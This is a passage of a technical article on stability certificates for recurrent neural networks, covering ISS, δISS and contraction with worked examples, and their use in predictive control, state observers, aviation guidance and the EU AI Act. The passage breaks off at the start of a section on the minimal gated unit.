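# Stability certificates for neural networks: why they are needed and how to keep them valid during training

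## What does it mean to certify that a neural network is stable?

A stability certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's behaviour stays within stated bounds for every input and starting point the proof covers. Anyone with the network's weights and the list of assumptions can check it. Stability certificates belong to control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that change over time. They matter most for networks that run continuously and reuse their own earlier results, such as models of chemical reactors, controllers of machines and filters that clean up video. In these networks, an error at one step carries into the next and can shrink or grow.

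A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, the weights, that turns an input into an output. Plenty of networks compute each output from scratch. A recurrent network also carries a list of internal numbers, its state, from one time step to the next. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, write such a network as a dynamical system:

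$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); \theta), \qquad y(t) = g(x(t), u(t); \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. The designer chooses the form of $f$ and $g$. In the recurrent networks most common in engineering, long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), $f$ contains gates, which are sub-formulas that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

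Training starts from random weights $\theta$, runs the network on recorded data and measures the mismatch with a single number, the loss $L$. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \nabla L(\theta)$ with a small step size $\tau$, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss does not cover runs longer than those recorded or inputs missing from the data, so stability has to be proved separately.

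### Four properties of the state

The smallest recurrent network has a single number as its state and no input: $h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t))$. The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged.

When $w = 0.9$, each step shrinks the state by at least a tenth, because tanh never increases a number's magnitude. A run that starts at 1 is below 0.015 after 40 steps, and runs from every other starting point also decay to 0.

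With $w = 1.2$ the state still cannot leave the range between −1 and 1, but close to zero each step now multiplies it by about 1.2. A run that starts at 0.01 climbs to +0.66 within 40 steps and stays there, while a run that starts at −0.01 ends at −0.66. The gap between the two runs grows from 0.02 to 1.32, and even after a million steps you can tell from the state which side of zero a run started on.

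The change happens at a weight of exactly 1. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that in a closely related cell, zero is a stable state up to that weight. Above it, zero becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one on each side of it (a pitchfork bifurcation). The cell's designers wanted this because two stable states can store one bit indefinitely. Learning can also carry a network across such a boundary without anyone intending it. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a three-neuron network as it learns. During training, the network's zero state loses stability and two attractors appear, which later vanish and then return.

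Four properties of increasing strength separate these behaviours.

**Boundedness** means that bounded inputs give bounded states. If $\|u(t)\| \le C_1$ at all times, then $\|x(t)\| \le C_2$ at all times for some $C_2$, where the double bars denote a vector's length in a chosen norm. Many recurrent networks are automatically bounded. For example, the minimal gated unit (MGU), a simplified GRU, forms each new state as a weighted average of the old state and a tanh value. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) proves that a state which starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there for any input and any weights. Because this holds for every choice of weights, an engineer learns very little from it. *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (Tanay, Sootla and colleagues, 2020) points out that any runaway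 model can be made bounded by squashing its final output, but the output then stays at its limit.

**Input-to-state stability (ISS)** adds that the contribution of the initial state dies out, so that what remains depends on how large the inputs are:

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t}\|u(s)\|\Big)$$

The function $\beta$ grows with the size of the initial state and falls to zero as time passes; $\gamma$ is zero for zero input and grows with the input. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, describes the idea as a transient effect laid over a long-run one. For the cell with an input, $h(t+1) = \tanh(0.9\,h(t) + u(t))$, both functions are easy to find. Each step gives $|h(t+1)| \le 0.9\,|h(t)| + |u(t)|$, and repeating the step and summing the geometric series gives

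$$|h(t)| \le 0.9^t\,|h(0)| + 10 \max_{s<t}|u(s)|.$$

With 1.2 in place of 0.9 no such bound exists, since at zero input the right-hand side would have to vanish while the state sits at 0.66. The cell is bounded and is not ISS. (Real networks also have biases, constant offsets inside $f$. De Carli and colleagues add a term for them to the right-hand side, so their version allows the state to settle near zero instead of at it.)

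The inputs cannot be left out, because a system that settles when undisturbed may not cope with even modest disturbances. Linear systems that settle without input do cope, but this does not hold in general (Dashkovskiy, 2025, *Introduction to input-to-state stability*). For example, the system $x(t+1) = (0.9 + u(t))\,x(t)$ decays by a tenth per step without input. Under a constant input of 0.2, it grows by a tenth per step and is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

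**Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS)** compares two runs of the same system, $a$ and $b$, and requires them to draw together up to a gap set by the difference between their inputs:

$$\|x_a(t) - x_b(t)\| \le \beta(\|x_a(0) - x_b(0)\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t}\|u_a(s) - u_b(s)\|\Big)$$

When the inputs are identical, the gap goes to zero, so the inputs alone determine the state in the long run. Bonassi and colleagues explain that this is useful in a model fitted to data because the state of a trained network usually has no physical meaning and no sensor measures it, so the user has to guess its starting value. In a δISS model, the effect of a wrong guess fades over time.

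A system can be ISS without being δISS, as another variation on the tanh cell shows. Let the input act on the weight, roughly as a gate does: $h(t+1) = \tanh((0.9 + u(t))\,h(t))$. If the inputs stay below 0.05 in size, each step shrinks the state by at least 5%. If the largest input is at least 0.05 in size, then $20\max|u|$ is at least 1, and tanh keeps the state below 1 in size. In both cases $|h(t)| \le 0.95^t|h(0)| + 20\max|u|$, which is an ISS bound. Now hold the input at 0.3 in two runs, one starting at 0.01 and the other at −0.01. The effective weight is 1.2, so the states move apart as before, and the gap never closes even though the inputs are identical.

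The same thing happens in architectures that people use. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) prove that a gated network designed to avoid chaotic behaviour is ISS for every choice of weights. They obtain δISS only under an extra condition on the weights, again because the state feeds into the gates.

**Contraction** is the most demanding of the four, and the easiest to work with, because it concerns a single step:

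$$\|f(x,u) - f(x',u)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x', u, \text{ with a fixed } \lambda < 1$$

In a contracting system, two runs under the same input lose at least a fixed fraction of their distance at every step. The cell with $w = 0.9$ contracts with factor $\lambda = 0.9$. If a change in the input also changes the next state by at most $\ell$ times as much, the geometric series above gives δISS, with $\beta(s,t) = \lambda^t s$ and $\gamma(s) = \ell s/(1-\lambda)$. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, list this as one of contraction's main attractions, and they stress that one may choose the measure of distance freely. A system that does not contract in Euclidean distance may still contract in another measure.

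Contraction requires runs to converge at a fixed rate, which convergence alone does not. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the example $x(t+1) = x(t)/\sqrt{x(t)^2+1}$. Every run goes to zero, but ever more slowly. A run that starts at 1 takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.01. Another of their examples shows that runs can converge to each other without staying bounded. In $x(t+1) = x(t)/2 - t/2 - 1$, the gap between any two runs halves at every step, but the run from zero goes through −1, −2, −3 and so on without end. This happens because the term $-t/2 - 1$, which can be read as an input, grows without limit. If the inputs are bounded, the runs of a contracting network with fixed weights stay bounded too.

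Authors differ in which property they call "stable". Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, mean contraction, while De Carli and colleagues, in two papers, aim for δISS. Miller and Hardt also explain how the stronger properties limit memory. In a contracting model, the influence of old inputs fades at a geometric rate, so the model cannot have long-term memory. A δISS certificate would be unsuitable for a task that needs the one-bit memory of the $w = 1.2$ cell.

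### A certificate worked by hand

None of the definitions can be checked directly, because each covers all runs over all time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found the standard solution in the 1890s. His method is to find a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step than before it. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way. It is then enough to check a single step from an arbitrary state, and stability follows for all time. The method extends to systems with inputs, where $V$ may rise by an amount that depends on the input. Sontag states the central theorem, for continuous time, that a system is ISS if and only if such a function exists.

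Here is a system small enough to do by hand:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared length, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, is the obvious candidate for $V$, but it fails because it can increase from one step to the next. For example, from $(0, 1)$ the next state is $(10,\ 0.5)$, and the squared length rises from 1 to 100.25.

Now weight the second coordinate more heavily. Take $V(x) = x^\top P x$ with $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 200)$, which is $x_1^2 + 200\,x_2^2$. Along the same run $V$ goes 200, 150, 112.5, 59.4. One run proves nothing, but the algebra for a general state is short:

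$$V(x) - V(Ax) = 0.75\,x_1^2 - 10\,x_1x_2 + 50\,x_2^2 = 0.75\left(x_1 - \tfrac{20}{3}x_2\right)^2 + \tfrac{50}{3}\,x_2^2$$

A sum of squares with positive factors is positive unless both coordinates are zero. So $V$ falls at every step from every nonzero state, and the line above is the certificate. The large entry 10 in $A$ lets the second coordinate increase the first one once, but that increase is already included in $V$ through the weight of 200 on the second coordinate.

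The certificate also bounds how fast the state shrinks. Davydov and Bullo give the test $A^\top P A \preceq \ell^2 P$, meaning that $x^\top(\ell^2P - A^\top PA)x \ge 0$ for every $x$. The smallest $\ell$ that passes here is about 0.966, so the system contracts by at least 3.4% per step when $\sqrt{V}$ measures distance. In ordinary length, the state after $t$ steps is at most $14.1 \times 0.966^t$ times as long as the initial state. This bound is rather loose. After ten steps from $(0,1)$, it is about 10, while the actual length is about 0.2.

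For a linear system, the condition on $P$ is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), meaning that the unknown matrix appears only linearly, and standard convex optimisation either finds a suitable $P$ or shows that none exists. There is no comparable guarantee for general networks. Engineers search for $V$ within a family of functions they can handle, and some researchers train a second network to serve as $V$.

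### When no certificate turns up

The plain squared length failed to certify a stable system. The weights $\mathrm{diag}(1, 150)$ would also fail, because the second weight must exceed 177.8 in this example. An engineer who tried only weights up to 150 would find no certificate, but would be wrong to conclude that the system is unstable.

A test like "the squared length falls at every step" is a sufficient condition, meaning that any system that passes is stable but a system that fails may be stable too. Such a condition is called conservative when many stable systems fail it. Conservatism often comes from convenient shortcuts. For instance, a common way to bound how much a network with several layers can stretch a distance is to multiply the stretching factors of the layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, and the next layer does the reverse.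 The product of the factors is 4, so the bound allows a fourfold stretch, even though the two layers together shrink every distance to a fifth.

De Carli and colleagues trained chaos-free networks without enforcing stability and report that the trained networks consistently violated the paper's sufficient condition for δISS. Because the condition is only sufficient, those networks may still be δISS. To show that one of them is not, someone would have to find two runs under the same input that stay apart.

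Tran and colleagues rely on a converse theorem by Jiang and Wang, which guarantees that a system has a Lyapunov function if it returns to its resting point from every start, at a rate that depends only on how far away it starts. The proof constructs the function by summing a suitable measure of distance over the whole future of the run. For the matrix $A$, summing the squared lengths gives roughly $1.33\,x_1^2 + 17.8\,x_1x_2 + 297.6\,x_2^2$, a second valid certificate. But this construction is circular for a nonlinear network, because computing the sum requires knowing in advance how every run ends.

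*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every choice of rational weights, whether a linear system in feedback with a neural network is globally asymptotically stable. A system is globally asymptotically stable if it stays near its resting point when it starts near it, and returns there from every starting state. The result holds even for networks whose only nonlinearity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis had already shown that the problem is undecidable for linear systems whose state is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping is the same as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - 1$, so a small network can reproduce it, and the problem is therefore undecidable for systems with ReLU networks too.

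Similar results have continued to appear. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves undecidability for continuous-time systems with polynomial equations. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves it for model predictive control, a widely used controller that solves a new optimisation problem at every step. That paper also notes that a problem that is undecidable for a large class can become decidable for a smaller one. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that is right about every network, but it may still be possible to prove a particular network stable, or to restrict attention to networks for which a simple sufficient condition guarantees stability.

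### Two other meanings of "stability"

Papers on neural networks use "stable" in at least three senses: a dynamical system is stable in Lyapunov's sense, small input changes produce small output changes, or training is well behaved. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) discusses all three. Certificates for the state concern the first sense, the stability of the dynamics.

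Any network, with or without a state, can be sensitive to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a network $\Phi$ measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest $L$ for which $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$. A bound on $L$ is a kind of certificate. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if a classifier's top score leads the runner-up by $m$, no change to the input smaller than $m/(2L)$ can alter the predicted class. For example, if $m = 2$ and $L = 10$, no change smaller than 0.1 can alter it. This guarantee matters because of adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them.

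Contraction is also a Lipschitz condition, applied to the step from one state to the next, with a constant below 1. When the constant is above 1, its size does not determine whether the dynamics are stable. The matrix $A$ above has a Lipschitz constant of about 10 in ordinary length, yet every run goes to zero. The tanh cell with $w = 1.2$ has a constant of only 1.2, yet its state never stops depending on the initial state.

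In the remaining sense, training is stable when the loss falls smoothly and the gradients neither explode nor vanish. This is linked to the network's dynamics because training a recurrent network sends gradients backwards through all its time steps. Miller and Hardt observe that these gradients cannot explode in contracting models, but they can still vanish. In the cell with $w = 0.9$, a gradient that travels back 50 steps keeps at most 0.5% of its size. Smooth training also does not guarantee that the trained network is contracting. If the data come from a device with two resting positions, gradient descent may correctly arrive at $w = 1.2$ while the loss falls smoothly.

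### What the proof covers

A short test can miss instability that appears later. Developers usually train recurrent networks that remove noise from video on clips of up to ten frames. In 2020, Tanay and colleagues retrained a published network of this kind and ran it on four videos of 1,600 frames, about a minute each. Picture quality held steady for between 200 and 1,500 frames, depending on the video. It then collapsed permanently on all four as coloured blotches spread over the image, a failure that a test on 150-frame clips would have missed.

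They note that proving such a model unstable can be easy, since one bad sequence is enough, while proving it stable by trial would require searching infinitely many sequences. They then used optimisation to search for bad sequences. This is far more effective than playing more videos, but they still claim only "reasonable confidence" when the search finds none. A certificate also covers the sequences that nobody has tried. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), on neural networks that steer a physical system, likewise treats a result as simulation evidence unless it is backed by a solved matrix inequality or a check over a whole region of states.

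What a certificate covers depends on its assumptions. For the MGU, De Carli and colleagues assume that every input and the initial state lie between −1 and 1. The assumption about the initial state is harmless, because the user sets that state, normally to zero. Engineers meet the assumption about inputs by rescaling the data, but in the work on chaos-free networks the scale comes from the training data alone. If a sensor later reports a value beyond anything in the training set, the input falls outside the allowed range, and the theorem doesn't cover what follows.

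The proof also applies to one fixed set of weights, so further training requires a new check. It assumes that $f$ is computed exactly, but a computer rounds at every step. A contraction factor of 0.9 leaves ample room for rounding errors, much more than a factor of 0.99999 does. Finally, the certificate applies only to the network, not to the process it models. De Carli and colleagues do not assume that the process generating their data is stable, so one can fit a provably δISS network to recordings of an unstable machine.

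## Who asks for proof of stability, and why are tests not enough?

Those who ask for proof that a network's state is stable are mainly control engineers. Their methods for steering a plant, and for estimating the parts of its state that no sensor measures, are much easier to justify when the effect of the model's initial state fades over time. European aviation guidance has several objectives on "stability", but none requires such a proof, and neither does the robustness article of the EU AI Act.

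### What aviation guidance means by stability

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in aviation. EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives on which to base later rules. It is not binding, but applicants can use it until those rules exist. Five of the objectives concern stability.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
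|---|---|---|
| LM-11, learning algorithm | Analyse how far the trained model changes when the training data or the random starting weights change | An analysis of such disturbances |
| LM-12, trained model | Verify stability under all intended operating conditions | Verification cases with disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise, including edge cases |
| IMP-09, deployed model | Repeat this verification on the model as implemented in software or hardware | The same kinds of cases |
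| LM-13, robustness | Verify the trained model's behaviour in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a promising addition |
| IMP-06, conversion | Verify that converting or compressing the model has not damaged its properties | Special verification methods, such as formal ones |

Formal methods prove statements about a program or model mathematically instead of testing it on examples. EASA expects to need them most for IMP-06. It considers their use for LM-13 limited to local evaluations, given the current state of research.

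An annex to the concept paper defines stability of the model as keeping the relation between input and output under small disturbances:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

This condition concerns sensitivity to the input. The tanh cell with weight 1.2 meets such a condition at every step, yet the effect of its initial state never fades. An applicant could take $x$ to be the whole input history and fix $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ for runs of any length. That would come closer to δISS, but it would not require the effect of the initial state to fade.

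A δISS certificate could nevertheless serve as evidence for LM-12 if the certified contraction factor $\lambda$ is small enough. If an input error enters the next state of a contracting network at full size, the resulting state error is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times the input error. With $\lambda = 0.9$, sensor noise of 0.01 shifts the state by at most 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.997$, the bound is 3.3, which is useless because the state always stays between −1 and 1. It would also make sense to recheck $\lambda$ under IMP-06, since storing the weights with fewer digits changes it slightly.

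EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules. It published a first proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Its subjects include technical robustness, explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). A second proposal is to connect this general framework to the existing aviation regulations. EASA's summary of the first proposal does not mention a stability proof. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular domains (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still preparing an industry standard for machine learning when Issue 2 came out.

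One likely reason this demand is missing is that much of the guidance was developed for networks without a state. EASA developed many of its ideas in two projects with the Swiss company Daedalean, one on visual landing guidance and one on spotting other aircraft with a camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from the second project, also examines how to combine the network with classical filtering and tracking, which links detections over time. At NASA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) similarly focuses mainly on feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. It lists evidence that could inform the US regulator, including formal methods, but leaves open how much evidence is enough.

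This could change as the guidance expands to cover controllers. EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper out for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, a method of training networks by trial and error that engineers often use for controllers. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present during operation. When a network acts on a machine without a person watching, it becomes hard to ignore how the two behave together over long periods.

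### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article prescribes no method of proof, so a provider could offer a stability certificate as part of the evidence for robustness, or rely instead on tests and a backup system.

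The article's passage on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. It addresses the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, not the kind of feedback that control engineers study. A recurrent network with fixed weights falls outside that passage, even if its state feeds back into itself at every step.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Aviation has its own route because EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that sets out these requirements.

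These texts require robustness, and a proof is one way to support it. The claim that verifiable stability is becoming a legal requirement therefore overstates their requirements.

### Why a predictive controller benefits from a model that forgets

Control engineers had a use for stability proofs before regulators wrote about neural networks. By 2019, Bugliari Armenio and colleagues had designed a model predictive controller for echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed internal weights. EASA's first guidance on machine learning came out in December 2021.

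Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by simulating a model. At each time step, it starts from an estimate of the current state and searches for the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of steps. It applies only the first input, then repeats the search from a new estimate.

Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear MPC design for incrementally ISS systems with application to GRU networks*, show exactly where δISS enters the stability proof. They assume the exponential form of δISS, in which the gap between two runs under the same inputs is at most $\mu\lambda^t$ times the initial gap, with $\lambda < 1$. The controller has to bring the state to a target $\bar x$, where a constant input $\bar u$ holds it. It minimises

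$$J = \sum_{\tau=0}^{N-1}\left(\|x_\tau - \bar x\|_Q^2 + \|u_\tau - \bar u\|_R^2\right) + \sum_{\tau=N}^{N+M}\|x_\tau - \bar x\|_S^2$$

where $\|v\|_Q^2$ means $v^\top Q v$, and $Q$, $R$ and $S$ are weight matrices that the engineer chooses. In the first sum the controller is free to choose the inputs. The second sum continues the simulation for another $M$ steps with the input held at $\bar u$. The proof uses the lowest achievable cost as a Lyapunov function, and this works only if three things hold.

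**The cost must be small near the target.** The controller can always hold the input at $\bar u$. In a δISS model the state then approaches $\bar x$ at the rate $\lambda$, so the squared distances add up to at most $\mu^2/(1-\lambda^2)$ times the squared initial distance. In the tanh cell with weight 1.2, a target of 0 and a starting state of 0.01, however, the state drifts to 0.66 when the input is held at zero, and each further step then adds about 0.43 to the sum of squares. This sum keeps growing with the length of the simulation, no matter how close to the target the run starts.

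**The cost must fall from one step to the next.** At the next step the controller can reuse the rest of its old plan and add $\bar u$ at the end. This removes the first term of the cost, which is a gain, but it adds a new term at the far end of the simulation. Meanwhile the state at step $N$ moves from the second sum into the first, where its weight is $Q$ instead of the larger $S$. The proof needs this saving to outweigh the new term. It does so if

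$$\mu^2\lambda^{2(M+1)}\,\bar s(S) < \underline{s}(S) - \bar s(Q)$$

where $\bar s$ and $\underline{s}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of a matrix, meaning the most and the least it can stretch a vector. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, some $M$ is always large enough. In the cell with weight 1.2 the state at step $N$ may be 0.01 while the state at the far end is 0.66, and then a longer simulation does not help.

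**The effect of errors in the state estimate must fade.** Each new simulation starts from a corrected estimate, so its prediction differs slightly from the previous one. In a δISS model the two predictions converge, and the correction's effect on the cost disappears as the estimate improves. In the cell with weight 1.2, however, a correction from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the whole forecast.

The controller may still work even if this proof fails. MPC can also stabilise systems that are unstable on their own. The classical way is to add a terminal cost, a set of states in which the plan must end, and a second control law known to work inside that set. Bonassi and colleagues point out that these can be laborious to compute and may need to be replaced when the target changes. With a δISS model, the engineer can use a longer simulation instead. Either way, the basic guarantee assumes that the plant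 behaves like the model, and a proof for the real control loop has to relax that assumption.

### Estimating a state that nobody measures

The controller needs the model's current state, which no sensor measures. A state observer estimates it by running a copy of the model alongside the plant. The copy receives the same inputs as the plant, and the observer corrects the copy's state using the difference between the measured and predicted outputs.

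Even an uncorrected copy of a δISS model eventually reaches the right state, so an observer certainly exists and the correction only has to speed up convergence. For GRUs, Bonassi and colleagues feed the correction into the gates and find the best correction gains by convex optimisation. They tested this on a seven-unit network that models a simulated acid-neutralisation process in 15-second steps. The correction improved the certified rate from 0.997 to 0.93. After 100 steps, or 25 minutes, the certified upper bound on the remaining error is 74% of the initial error without the correction and 0.07% with it.

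Without δISS, there may be no observer at all. Suppose the plant is the cell with weight 1.2 at zero input, and the sensor measures only the size of the state, not its sign. Runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 then produce identical readings forever, so no correction can distinguish them. If the sensor also measures the sign, adding half of the measured difference inside the copy's tanh reduces the copy's error by at least 30% per step. A good observer can therefore exist without δISS, but the engineer has to find one and prove that it works.

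Some networks need no observer. The 2021 survey by Bonassi and colleagues describes NNARX models, whose state is a list of recent inputs and measured outputs, all of which the controller already has.

### Virtual sensors and embedded controllers

A virtual sensor computes an unmeasured quantity, such as a concentration inside a reactor, from measured ones. During operation it often has no true reading to correct it, so if the network starts in the wrong state, only its own dynamics can remove the error. δISS therefore matters more here than for an observer.

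The rate matters as well. In the acid network, the certified rate of 0.997 guarantees that an error in the state falls to 1% of its size within about 1,530 steps, or more than six hours. At a rate of 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 steps, or 11 minutes. A network with either rate is δISS, but the difference would matter a great deal to an operator who restarts the sensor every morning.

An embedded controller, a program on a small computer built into a machine, may run for months without a restart. If a faulty reading disturbs the state of a recurrent controller, δISS guarantees that the effect fades once the readings are correct again. This guarantee covers only the controller itself and assumes that its later inputs are the same as they would have been without the fault. In a real machine, the fault also changes how the machine moves, and therefore the controller's later inputs.

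Some embedded networks have no internal state. The 2021 survey describes networks that imitate an MPC law because solving an optimisation problem at every step would take too long. Such a network can map the machine's current state directly to an action, in which case the stability question concerns only the loop it forms with the machine.

### How far tests can go

The acid example also shows why engineers use tests even when they have a proof. Bonassi and colleagues chose $S = 2Q$, with $Q$ the identity matrix, and $\mu^2 = 7$, which turns the condition on the simulation length $M$ into $14\lambda^{2(M+1)} < 1$. With the certified rate $\lambda = 0.997$, $M$ had to be at least 440, so the controller would have had to simulate almost two hours ahead at every step.

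They considered this excessive and instead estimated the rate from 100,000 simulated runs of 300 steps, with random starting states and inputs. The estimate was about 0.9, which reduced the required $M$ to 15, and they used 20. (The published rate is rounded. With exactly 0.9 the formula gives 12.) In simulation, the controller settled within 0.02 pH of its targets and took about 0.2 seconds per step.

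The paper justifies the sampling by noting that δISS guarantees some rate below 1, which is true but does not establish that 0.9 is such a rate. With the certified rate of 0.997 and $M = 20$, the left-hand side of the condition is about 12, when it must be below 1. The proof therefore covers the controller that was run only if the sampled rate also holds for runs that were not simulated. The true rate may well be close to 0.9, since the certified one is conservative, but this part of the argument rests on a test.

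Random tests can miss a failure even when it is easy to produce. The earlier cell in which the input acts on the weight, $h(t+1) = \tanh((0.9 + u(t))\,h(t))$, is not δISS, because under a constant input of 0.3, runs that start on opposite sides of zero stay apart. But when each input is drawn at random between −0.3 and 0.3, the gap between two starting states typically shrinks by about 12% per step, so the system looks δISS. To push the runs apart for 40 steps in a row, every input has to exceed 0.1, and the chance of this is $(1/3)^{40}$, or less than one in $10^{19}$. Even 100,000 runs of 300 steps would almost certainly contain no such stretch.

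A tester who tried constant inputs would find this failure at once. But that test is obvious only to someone who already suspects what the bad input looks like, even though real plants often hold an input constant for hours. An optimised search like the one Tanay and colleagues ran on video networks would also find the failure, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

Tests can bound the probability of failure. If $n$ independent random runs contain no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 runs. A run of 300 steps in the acid process lasts 75 minutes, and a year contains about 7,000 such runs, so the bound still allows roughly one failure every five years. That may be acceptable for a pilot plant with an operator on site, but across a fleet of ten thousand machines the same bound allows several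 failures a day. The bound also assumes that the inputs in operation resemble those in the test.

Testing is also necessary for everything a stability proof doesn't cover. For example, a network that always outputs zero is δISS but useless. Only comparing a model's outputs with data shows whether the model is accurate.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

The best argument against requiring a proof is that the network does not have to be trustworthy on its own. A runtime monitor can check the system during operation and switch to a simpler, well-understood controller when something looks wrong. Agogino and colleagues list two such monitoring tools, Copilot and R2U2, among their methods for supporting certification, and the fail-safe plans in Article 15 follow the same idea. For a network too large for any known certificate, this approach may be the only practical option.

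A monitor with a fallback works well when the failure is visible and slow. The video networks of Tanay and colleagues carry their errors in the state, so resetting the state when coloured blotches appear would be a reasonable remedy for a film viewer. A fast-moving machine is harder to protect because the monitor has to react while the fallback controller can still recover. This requires a proof of which states allow recovery, but the proof concerns a smaller system and, for a simple fallback controller, is often easier than proving that the network is stable.

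Monitors are less effective at catching a network that settles into a plausible but wrong state. In the cell with weight 1.2, both 0.66 and −0.66 are normal values, so a range check on the output would accept either. A predictive controller can detect the error by comparing its predictions with measurements, but a virtual sensor usually has no measurement to compare with. A simple precaution is to run two copies of the network from different starting states and raise an alarm if they stay apart. This would expose the problem in the cell with weight 1.2 if the two copies start on opposite sides of zero.

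A certificate needs a monitor too, because it holds only while its assumptions do. If the proof assumes inputs between −1 and 1, a few lines of code can check every reading against these limits before the network uses it. According to Cima and colleagues, performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if incoming data are also checked against the distribution identified during development. This is harder than checking a range, because every reading can lie within its limits while the combination of readings never occurred in training. A δISS proof that covers all inputs in the range still holds in that case, but the model's predictions may no longer be accurate.

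## How is a stability condition on the weights derived, and how strict is it?

To derive a stability condition on the weights, an engineer compares two runs of the network under the same input, bounds how much each part of the formula can stretch the gap between their states in one time step, and requires the total stretch factor to stay below 1. Each bound assumes a worst case, but the worst cases usually cannot all happen at once, so many stable networks fail the test.

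### The plain tanh network

With many units instead of one, the tanh cell becomes

$$h(t+1) = \tanh\big(W h(t) + B u(t)\big)$$

where $W$ is the square matrix of recurrent weights, $B$ holds the input weights, and tanh acts on each coordinate separately. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, so $|\tanh a - \tanh b| \le |a-b|$ for any two numbers. Applied to two runs, this gives

$$\|h_a(t+1) - h_b(t+1)\| \le \|W\|\,\|h_a(t)-h_b(t)\| + \|B\|\,\|u_a(t)-u_b(t)\|$$

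Here $\|W\|$, the norm of the matrix, is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If $\|W\| < 1$, the network contracts with factor $\lambda = \|W\|$, and δISS follows by the same geometric series as before. The input weights only affect how far a difference in the inputs pushes the runs apart. Biases would cancel in the subtraction, so they can take any value.

The norm depends on how one measures length. For ordinary length, $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value. If the length of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value (the infinity norm), then $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. The two can disagree about the same network:

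$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W_1$ has a 2-norm of 0.85 and an infinity norm of 1.2, while $W_2$ has a 2-norm of 1.27 and an infinity norm of 0.9. Both networks contract, but each passes only one of the two tests because only one of its norms is below 1.

For a single unit, the test is almost exact. When $w > 1$, the cell has two resting states, and when $w < -1$, it can alternate forever between a positive and a negative value, so it is not δISS in either case. The test becomes conservative with two or more units, because one step can undo a stretch in one direction from the step before.

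### The minimal gated unit

Gates complicate the derivation because they multiply the state by a number that itself depends on the state. The MGU is the simplest case:

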